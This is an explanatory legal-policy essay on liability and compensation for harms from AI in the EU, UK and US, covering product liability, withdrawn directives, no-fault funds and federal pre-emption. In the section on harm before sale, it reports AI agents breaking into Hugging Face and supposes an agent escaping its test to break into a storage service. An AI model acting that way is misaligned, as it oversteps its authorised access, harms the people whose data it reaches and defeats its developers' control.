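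It is less clear whether the directive covers what a chatbot writes. One of its recitals (introductory notes that guide courts) states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product, and an AI company could compare its chatbot to that newspaper. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice. Another recital supports that argument by keeping makers liable when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

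The maker is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. Volunteers who write open-source software are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its own product is liable for the code's defects.

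A hospital that only uses an AI tool is not its maker, but it becomes one if it substantially modifies the tool without the developer's involvement and puts it into service. A patient would then have a strict liability claim against the hospital, which may have more money than the developer.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work. Only individuals can claim, not companies. Whether they receive compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

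Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give a right to compensation under the directive. Victims may still claim for these under other laws, because the directive leaves contract law, fault-based claims and data protection law in place, unlike pre-emption in the United States, which can block other claims. A device maker cannot defeat a claim just by showing that its product had official approval. Compliance with a legal requirement is a defence only if it caused the defect. Member states may not make the directive's own rules stricter or more lenient, except on a few listed points.

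### Getting evidence and proving the claim

Suppose Ruth had been scanned in Germany in 2027 with a newly released tool, and the missed tumour had cost her €100,000. If she sues the developer and shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the court can require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand.

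She can use the right only against defendants, so she may need another legal basis to get records from a hospital she has not sued. The right also begins too late to help her decide whether to sue.

Ruth still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. But the court must presume a defect or a causal link in the situations below, unless the developer proves otherwise.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
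|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | The tool was defective |
| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The tool was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | The tool was defective |
| The tool was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

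The last row would probably help Ruth most. The recitals list machine learning as something that can make proof difficult, and she would not have to explain how the model works to show that difficulty. They also note that national courts often demand a high degree of probability. Suppose experts estimate a 70 per cent chance that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her the loss. A court that normally requires near-certainty would reject her claim under that standard, but it might accept 70 per cent as "likely". If the chance were 40 per cent, as in the earlier example, the presumption probably would not help her.

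### Defences and shared blame

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer can therefore still be liable if a model under its control changes after sale and becomes defective.

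Another defence protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Ruth's developer might use this defence for a blind spot near the heart. But the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a single published study of the blind spot could defeat it.

Member states may drop this defence, and their choices differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), from the law firm Covington & Burling, lists nine countries that are keeping it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead to forum shopping.

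The scope for that is probably limited. EU rules generally apply the product liability law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there, so Ruth could not get Finnish law by suing in Helsinki. But court procedure depends on where she sues. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents from information it already holds, while Finland's covers only existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing to disclose it.

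The rules on shared blame favour victims. Companies liable under the directive for the same harm are jointly and severally liable. A company also can't reduce what it owes because someone outside the directive, such as a careless radiologist, contributed to the harm. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the payment, so if a court put 10 per cent of the blame on Ruth, as in the earlier example, the developer would owe her the full €90,000. A rule like this would have made Tesla pay the driver's share in the Benavides case.

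A developer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and national law can't cap it. Warnings also can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so developers lose much of the protection that American manufacturers get from warning the doctor.

None of this helps if the developer has no money, because the directive does not require makers to carry insurance. It allows member states to set up special funds for the victims of insolvent makers, but does not require them to. The hospital could still have to pay under German fault law, and a certifier might too, as in the PIP litigation.

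### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, and another twelve countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but its government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. As of August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

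A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. She would have to use the older national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that fails, she may be able to claim damages from the state for missing the deadline, under a rule the Court of Justice laid down in 1991, but she would have to win another lawsuit to get them.

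The new rules also don't apply to products already on the market. The original text covered products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law covered those marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) closed this gap by changing the new directive's cutoff to 8 December.

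A tool that a hospital bought in 2025 therefore stays under the older law, which does not mention software. But if an update or the model's own learning substantially changes the tool, it counts as a new product from then on. Ruth would need to know when that happened, so the record of software versions matters in Europe too.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The AI liability directive would have applied to fault-based claims. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main provisions: easier proof for claimants, court orders for evidence from AI providers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. A person could have asked a court for evidence about a high-risk system before suing if the company had already refused to provide it. The proposal would have helped people prove claims that national law already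 recognised, without making any new kind of loss recoverable.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The withdrawal became official that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

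Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the AI liability directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). The risk was real, because each state would have fitted the directive into its own law on fault. But withdrawing it leaves 27 different laws on fault, with no common rules on AI.

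The law professor Philipp Hacker had proposed a single regulation instead of two directives as another way to reduce fragmentation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so victims would not have to wait for national parliaments to act. In a 2024 study for the European Parliament, he recommended turning the AI proposal into a regulation on liability for software in general. The uneven progress on the product liability directive supports his argument. But a regulation would also have needed the member states' agreement, and they could not agree even on a directive that mostly eased the burden of proof.

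### Four harms

The table shows which laws could lead to payment for four kinds of AI harm, for products marketed after 8 December 2026.

| Harm | Product liability directive | National law on fault, contract or discrimination | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from a faulty medical AI | Yes | Yes, if the developer, hospital or doctor was careless | Not for the injury itself |
| Money wasted by a purchasing agent | No | Mainly contract law; fault law in some countries | Usually not |
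| Discriminatory refusal | No | Yes, if the victim can get evidence | Sometimes |
| Break-in by an agent under test | Probably not against the developer | Yes, if the developer was careless | Sometimes, for leaked personal data |

The medical injury is the most likely to be compensated, because Ruth has a strict liability claim against the developer and a separate fault claim against the hospital. If the court finds that the tool was as safe as people could expect, the first claim fails, but she may still show that the hospital used the tool badly. Both claims could fail if an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference.

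Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to buy one €300 concert ticket and it buys ten, all non-refundable. She has lost €2,700 but suffered no injury, so the directive does not apply. If the agent had wiped her family photos, the directive would have covered the cost of recovering them.

For the tickets, her first claim would be under her contract with the agent's provider. EU consumer rules entitle her to a remedy when a digital service does not work as promised, but that may be only a refund of a €20 subscription. National law decides whether she can also claim the €2,700. France generally compensates pure economic loss caused by fault, while Germany usually does so only through contract. If her instructions to the agent were vague, or she could not prove what they were, she might recover nothing. The withdrawn directive could have helped her prove fault in France, but it would not have given her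 a new claim in Germany.

The withdrawal of the AI liability directive probably hurts victims of discriminatory refusals most. EU law already bans discrimination in hiring, and the employer has to justify itself once an applicant shows facts that suggest bias, but those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to give any information can count against the employer. The directive could have helped applicants find evidence by letting a court order disclosure of the AI vendor's test results.

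Data protection law is a partial substitute. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Someone harmed by a breach can claim compensation for financial loss and distress, but must prove both the breach and the harm. An explanation of one person's score also won't show how the tool treated other people.

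### Harm before a product is on sale

Companies can cause harm with AI systems they have not yet sold. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Suppose an unreleased agent escapes a developer's test and breaks into an online storage service that holds Ruth's files.

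Under the directive, the developer is not liable if it proves it had neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of business. Ruth could argue that a commercial test in Europe meets this definition. Her argument would be weaker if the test ran on servers in California, and no court has decided the question.

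The directive also limits who can claim and for what. The storage service can't claim because it is a company. Ruth could claim for files the agent destroyed if she used them only privately, but not for files it copied, because the directive leaves data leaks to data protection law. Under that law, the service may owe her compensation if its security was inadequate. A claim against the developer is less certain, because the developer may not count as responsible for handling her data.

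Ruth might still have a strict liability claim against someone else. If the agent got in through a security flaw in software already on the market, the maker of that software can be liable for the destroyed files. An intruder's use of the flaw does not reduce what the maker owes. It would be odd if the software maker had to pay without fault, while the company whose agent broke in paid only if Ruth could prove carelessness.

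Fault law is therefore the main route against the developer. Ruth would have to show that the developer should have isolated the test better, and the evidence would be in the developer's internal records. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

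### How the AI Act's delay affects proof

The EU's AI Act does not give injured people a right to compensation, but it can help them prove a claim, because breaching a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect. The Act contains many such rules for high-risk systems, including a duty to build them to log their own operation.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A 2026 regulation delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The first standard appeared only in October 2026.

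Suppose Ruth's tool keeps no log of what it reported. If the developer first sells it in 2029, its failure to build in the required logging can create a presumption that the tool is defective. If the developer first sells it in 2027, Ruth has neither the log nor a presumption based on the AI Act. She would have to show a breach of the existing medical device rules or rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. The AI Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay could affect claims for years after 2028.

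The effect on fault claims is similar but weaker. From December 2027, a developer of hiring software must check its training data for bias, and a rejected applicant could cite a failure to check as evidence of carelessness. Before then, she has to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have checked anyway. She can point out that the duty has been in a published law since 2024, but the developer can answer that legislators chose to give companies more time to comply.

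The delay would also have weakened the AI liability directive, because its presumption of causation relied partly on breaches of the same duties. Even if the member states had agreed on it in 2025, claimants would have had to wait until the end of 2027 for much of the benefit.

### The argument in Parliament

The European Parliament debated AI liability again on 22 October 2026, and the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the AI liability directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to revive it. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying that everyone expects the manufacturer to pay when that happens.

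Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. She had led Parliament's work on the package that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Both arguments are incomplete. The charger comparison works for injuries, but the 2024 directive already makes AI developers liable for those in much the same way as charger makers. It works less well for discrimination or wasted money, because charger makers are not strictly liable for those either. Kokalari's rulebook provides for fines but not for compensation, and the rules most useful to claimants have not yet taken effect. A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new directive. But waiting will not show how well the directive handles discrimination or pure economic loss, because it does not cover them.

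### England relies on existing law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, argued in a legal statement first published in draft in January 2026 that existing English law can deal with harm from AI. In its view, responsibility falls on the people and companies behind an AI system, and courts can apply the ordinary rules of negligence and contract to them as cases arise. The statement does not bind judges, but they may well find it persuasive.

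English law has some advantages for claimants. A court can order a likely defendant to disclose documents before a claim begins, which the EU directive does not require. Defendants who cause the same indivisible injury are generally jointly and severally liable. Ruth could sue an English hospital for negligence without any new legislation.

Her claim against the developer would be harder. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's older directive, defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether software sold on its own qualifies. If it doesn't, she would have to prove negligence without the EU's presumptions to help her with a complex model. Courts could adapt the law, but only if she or someone before her can afford to bring a test case. The taskforce may be right that English law can identify who is responsible, but identifying the company doesn't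 make its fault easier to prove.

The new EU rules will apply in Northern Ireland, but not in the rest of the United Kingdom, because Northern Ireland still follows some EU law on goods. It has to implement the directive by the same December deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast injured by diagnostic software could then have a strict liability claim, while a patient in Liverpool injured by the same software might have to prove that its developer was careless.

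## One exclusive scheme in place of many: vaccine funds, automated-car insurance and federal pre-emption

Lawmakers can also replace the existing routes to compensation with a single scheme for every victim. The United States has done this twice for vaccines, and one of the two funds has paid a far larger share of claims than the other.

### Two vaccine funds

In the 1980s a wave of lawsuits drove some vaccine makers out of the American market, and the others raised their prices. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), which now covers 16 types of vaccine, including those for flu and measles. An injured person files a petition against the government and doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A 75-cent tax on each dose pays for the awards.

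One of eight special masters, who work much like judges, decides each petition. An official table lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon after the injection they must begin. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise she must prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The fund normally pays her lawyer even if she loses, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her claim.

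The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the narrow path to court that the VICP leaves. A petitioner can reject the special master's decision and sue the vaccine's maker, or withdraw and sue if there is no decision after 240 days. But she gives up any award, and the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects. In 2011 the Supreme Court read that bar to cover all design-defect claims, so the main claims left concern faulty manufacture and inadequate warnings. In March 2025 a federal judge in North Carolina ruled against a large group of people who had taken this path to sue Merck over its HPV vaccine, because federal law pre-empted their warning claims.

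Congress created the second fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), in 2005. It covers injuries from vaccines, drugs and devices used in a declared public health emergency, including Covid-19 vaccines. Congress feared that companies would not make such products quickly if patients could sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) explains that the CICP is the only remedy for these injuries, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Officials decide the claims, and no court can review their decisions.

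The table combines official figures with the two programmes' rules.

| | VICP | CICP (Covid-19 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 since 1988 | 14,152 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible for payment | 13,310 (49.9%) | 109 (1.5%) |
| Usual deadline for an injury claim | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof if no table applies | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid" evidence |
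| Pain and suffering | Covered | Not covered |
| Lawyer's fees | Fund normally pays | Claimant pays |
| Review by a court | Yes | No |

The claim counts come from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which helps to run the VICP and decides CICP claims. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) covers the VICP up to 1 August 2026, and HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) runs to 1 June. By 1 June, only 60 of the 109 eligible Covid-19 claimants had been paid. Most of the others were waiting for HRSA to calculate their payments.

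The VICP's overall compensation rate understates how often it pays now. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012 it dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, most of them claiming that vaccines had caused autism. Of the petitions it decided in fiscal year 2025, it found 80 per cent eligible for payment. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury.

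The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid petitioners about $5 billion and their lawyers another $650 million. Its awards averaged about $138,000 in fiscal year 2025, well below the long-run average of $378,000. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, links the decline to milder injuries, such as shoulder damage from a badly placed needle, which was added to the programme's injury table in 2017. By March 2026, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program had paid 81 claims across all products, 60 of them for less than $10,000. One person received $5.9 million, nearly half of the programme's total payments.

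The closed scheme isn't much faster either. A VICP petition takes two to three years on average. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* reports that by June 2024 a full CICP review took 24 months on average, and even a rejection at the first eligibility check took 14 months. The CICP had four staff when the pandemic began. At HRSA's pace between April 2025 and June 2026, clearing the 6,745 pending Covid-19 claims would take more than two more years.

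### Why the second fund pays so few people

Some of the difference between the two funds is unrelated to access to court. Covid-19 vaccines were new, so scientists knew less about their side effects than about those of older vaccines. About a fifth of the CICP's Covid-19 claims concern products other than vaccines or products that are unclear. The VICP pays lawyers only for reasonable claims, so lawyers have a reason to turn away weak ones before filing. CICP claims usually aren't screened this way, so more of them may be hopeless.

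HRSA rejected 2,944 Covid-19 claims because medical records were missing and 2,633 because they were filed late. These paperwork failures make up three quarters of its decisions. Of the claims that either succeeded or failed on proof or injury, still only 7 per cent succeeded.

The lack of a table probably matters a lot, because without one every Covid-19 claimant has to prove causation individually, to a higher standard than a court would apply. The Department of Health and Human Services planned to propose a Covid-19 table in November 2026 and take public comments until January 2027, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. A table could help people with recognised side effects, such as inflammation of the heart muscle, but it would not by itself revive a claim that failed for missing records.

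Exclusivity makes such failures final. A claimant can ask HRSA to reconsider but can't submit new documents. By July 2024 its review panels had considered 392 requests and sent only three back for medical review. The panels are separate from the fund's staff, but they see the same file and apply the same rules, so they provide little of the diversity that Clopton thinks a second enforcer needs.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, an exclusive scheme can be better for victims than several independent routes if it pays often enough. The VICP may well do so for people with an injury on its table, but the CICP seems to pay too rarely to make up for barring every other route. The official rates are shares of claims filed, though, and nobody knows how many injured people never filed. We also can't tell how many Covid-19 claimants would have won in court, where they would have had to pay for experts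 and, in most cases, prove fault or a defect.

### Britain makes the car's insurer pay first

When a conventional car injures someone in Britain, the driver's insurer normally pays if the driver was at fault. A self-driving car may have no driver to blame, so the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the car's insurer liable for an accident the car causes while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to find a defect or decide whether to sue the carmaker or the software developer.

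Suppose a self-driving car hits Ruth in Leeds and she loses £100,000. A court finds her 10 per cent to blame for stepping out without looking, so the car's insurer owes her £90,000. If faulty software caused the crash, the insurer can claim that sum from the carmaker. If the carmaker has no money, the insurer bears the loss.

The Act treats people inside the car less generously than bystanders. A policy may deny cover to an insured person who failed to install an update he knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Ruth would still be paid, and the insurer could try to recover the money from him if the policy allowed. Someone who carelessly let the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate gets nothing from the insurer if that alone caused the accident.

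Unlike the vaccine funds, the British scheme isn't exclusive. The Act leaves everyone else's liability in place, so Ruth could still sue the carmaker. She would rarely need to, but the option would help if she had a loss the Act doesn't cover, or if the insurer disputed that the car was driving itself. Goudkamp notes in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that the same insurer has to cover both the car and the person in charge of it. If that person was driving carelessly, the same company would pay Ruth's claim.

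Evidence could still be a problem, because the Act doesn't say what data a car must record or how long anyone must keep it, an omission Goudkamp finds striking. This matters less to Ruth than it would in a product liability case, since she doesn't have to explain why the car failed. But the insurer needs the data to recover its money from the carmaker.

This part of the Act came into force on 21 April 2021, but it has had little chance to work. When Goudkamp wrote, no court had interpreted it and no car on sale in Britain was autonomous enough to qualify. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. A broader law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, replaces the list with a system of authorisation. The government aimed to have that system fully working in the second half of 2027 and planned pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026. The design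 is promising, but there is no record of payments to compare with that of the vaccine funds.

The British scheme also wouldn't have covered the crash in Key Largo, because Autopilot needs a driver to watch the road. The victims would still have done better in Britain, because drivers there must have unlimited cover for injuries to other people. In 2019 Florida didn't require most drivers to carry any such cover. The British scheme extends a strong system of compulsory insurance, so a country without one would have to build it first.

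### Nuclear operators answer for everyone

Channelling rules direct all claims for a harm to one designated payer. Nuclear law is the purest example. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault for an accident and must carry insurance. Victims can't sue the company that built the reactor, even if the reactor's design caused the accident.

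In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reaches a similar result by another method. Suppliers can still be liable, but the operator's cover pays on their behalf. That cover comes from private insurance and from a pool to which every reactor owner contributes after a large accident. It totals roughly $16 billion, and victims can claim no more than that unless Congress provides more.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the plant's operator, TEPCO, was the only party liable for compensation, and Japanese law set no upper limit on what it owed. TEPCO's compulsory cover was 120 billion yen per site, but it has since paid more than 10 trillion yen with the help of government funding. Without that help, channelling would have left the victims with claims against a bankrupt company and nobody else to sue.

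### Could a fund work for AI?

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) proposes no-fault compensation for patients injured by medical AI. It argues that negligence and product liability are poorly suited to such injuries, because a patient may be unable to show whether the mistake was the doctor's or the software's. A no-fault scheme wouldn't require her to show this. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) also lists special no-fault systems as a possible reform, alongside changes to insurance and the standard of care.

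Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose a similar plan for highly automated vehicles in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. Manufacturers would finance a fund that pays for injuries from the vehicles' operation, and victims would lose most of their right to sue. The plan would start only once such vehicles were common. Abraham and Rabin think that arguments over algorithm design would make ordinary lawsuits slow and expensive, and that manufacturers are best placed to reduce accidents.

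The nuclear model appeals to people who worry about much larger harms. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends that developers of the most advanced AI models have strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe, and that they be required to buy insurance. Trout argues that without insurance, a developer couldn't pay for a loss greater than the company's worth, and that insurers would study and monitor the risk because their money would be at stake.

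A fund would give Ruth the most help with her missed tumour. Its table could list "a tumour visible on a scan that an authorised tool marked as clear", and the fund could presume that the delay caused harm if the cancer had advanced by the time of diagnosis. She wouldn't have to explain the model's error or divide the blame between the developer and the radiologist. But she would still have to know that an AI tool had read her scan, so the fund would need a rule that hospitals tell patients when this happens.

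The cost depends on how the scheme treats causation. Suppose hospitals run 10 million scans a year through AI tools, and missed tumours cost 500 patients $100,000 each. A levy of $5 a scan would cover that. Suppose the tools also miss tumours in another 2,000 patients, whom an earlier diagnosis would not have helped. If the fund's administrators can't tell the two groups apart and pay everyone the same amount, the levy rises to $25. If they require strict proof to keep the levy down, the fund starts to resemble the CICP. The vaccine tax can be as low as 75 cents because the VICP compensates only about one person for every million doses.

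A compensation fund is harder to finance for AI that isn't sold by the unit. A hospital can pay a levy on each scan, but many people use chatbots for free, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer. A tax on large developers' revenue would raise money, but those developers would pay for harm from small vendors' tools. Compulsory insurance avoids that problem but needs insurers willing to sell it, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

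The strongest objection to a general AI fund is that it would have to cover too many kinds of harm. A vaccine has a short list of known side effects, most of which appear within days or weeks. AI systems can contribute to a suicide, a car crash, a refused loan or a wrongly bought ticket, and no table could sensibly cover them all. Trout's scheme avoids this problem by covering only catastrophes, so it would not compensate Ruth. A fund for one type of product, such as authorised diagnostic tools, seems much more workable.

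Such a fund also wouldn't have to bar lawsuits. In a medical version of the British rule, the hospital's insurer would pay Ruth's $90,000 first and then seek the developer's $60,000 share. She would have one obvious place to claim and would keep her other claims in case the insurer refused. The likely objection is that hospitals would pay higher premiums for software they didn't design, and might then avoid useful tools.

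### Federal bills that close routes without replacing them

Pre-emption can leave a victim with less than either vaccine fund offers. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have made several attempts to displace state AI laws. How each attempt would affect Ruth depends on whether it would displace only AI-specific statutes or also ordinary negligence and product liability law.

| Text | Ordinary injury claims under state law | Federal remedy for victims |
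|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (May 2025) | Probably preserved | None |
| RISE Act (June 2025) | Barred against many developers when a professional used the tool | None |
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Preserved unless they conflict with the bill | Right to sue over a defective AI product |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Unaffected | None |
| House draft (June 2026) | Probably preserved | None reported |
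| Senate draft (September 2026) | Unclear | Depends on who can enforce its duty of care |

The House moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. It made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so Ruth could probably still have sued the developer for negligence. But states might have been unable to enforce a law that gave AI victims special rights, such as strict liability for developers. The House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025.

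Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect a developer from civil claims over an AI product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor, used it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the product works and its limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Lummis reasons that a professional who understands a tool should be responsible for relying on it. With the earlier percentages, Ruth would lose her claim to the developer's $60,000 and, under several liability, would be left with only the hospital's $30,000.

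The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes the opposite approach. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones, while letting states give victims stronger protection. A patient in a state whose courts treat software as a service would gain a claim she may not have now. Opponents object that the threat of lawsuits could slow innovation, and small developers would struggle most with the cost.

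In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's injury law, so it doesn't affect Ruth's claim. In March 2026 the White House went further, recommending that Congress leave states free to enforce general laws, including those on fraud and child safety, but bar them from penalising a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. If Congress extended that bar to damages, it could defeat claims like those of the Tumbler Ridge families, who say that ChatGPT's maker failed to act on warning signs about the shooter.

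### Two drafts from 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would face audits twice a year.

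Negligence law doesn't target AI models, so it would probably survive under that wording. State laws about how employers or hospitals use AI might survive too, since the freeze concerns development. But a developer could argue that a verdict over its training methods is a state rule about development. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about approved medical devices in *Riegel*, so victims would benefit greatly from a clear exception for injury claims.

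Even a clear exception to pre-emption doesn't always preserve common-law claims. Under the federal car safety statute, meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from liability at common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman claimed that her 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the majority thought a duty to install airbags would conflict with that policy.

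This matters for the Senate's draft AI bill, which Stan (2026) describes from a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care and the government to have power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. If an agency reviewed a model and allowed its release, and the model then injured someone, the developer could argue, as Honda did, that a jury can't penalise it for a release the government chose to allow. If victims could sue for breach of the federal duty, they might have a better claim than many states offer, but if only the government could enforce that duty, they would receive no compensation directly from it.

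Supporters of a national standard make much the same arguments about cost and consistency as Thomason and colleagues make for medical AI. Many also fear that state rules will slow American developers in their competition with China. As with medical devices, these arguments are stronger against state regulations than against injury claims, so it matters that several of these texts leave general law in place.

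Opponents of pre-emption say that states have acted while Congress has not. Forty state attorneys general objected to the 2025 moratorium on those grounds. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the June 2026 draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times reported. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The opponents' strongest argument about compensation is that a three-year freeze could block new state rights for victims while offering no federal ones.

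Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and the drafts are competing with them. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a general law displacing state AI rules, so Ruth's state claims were unchanged. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.
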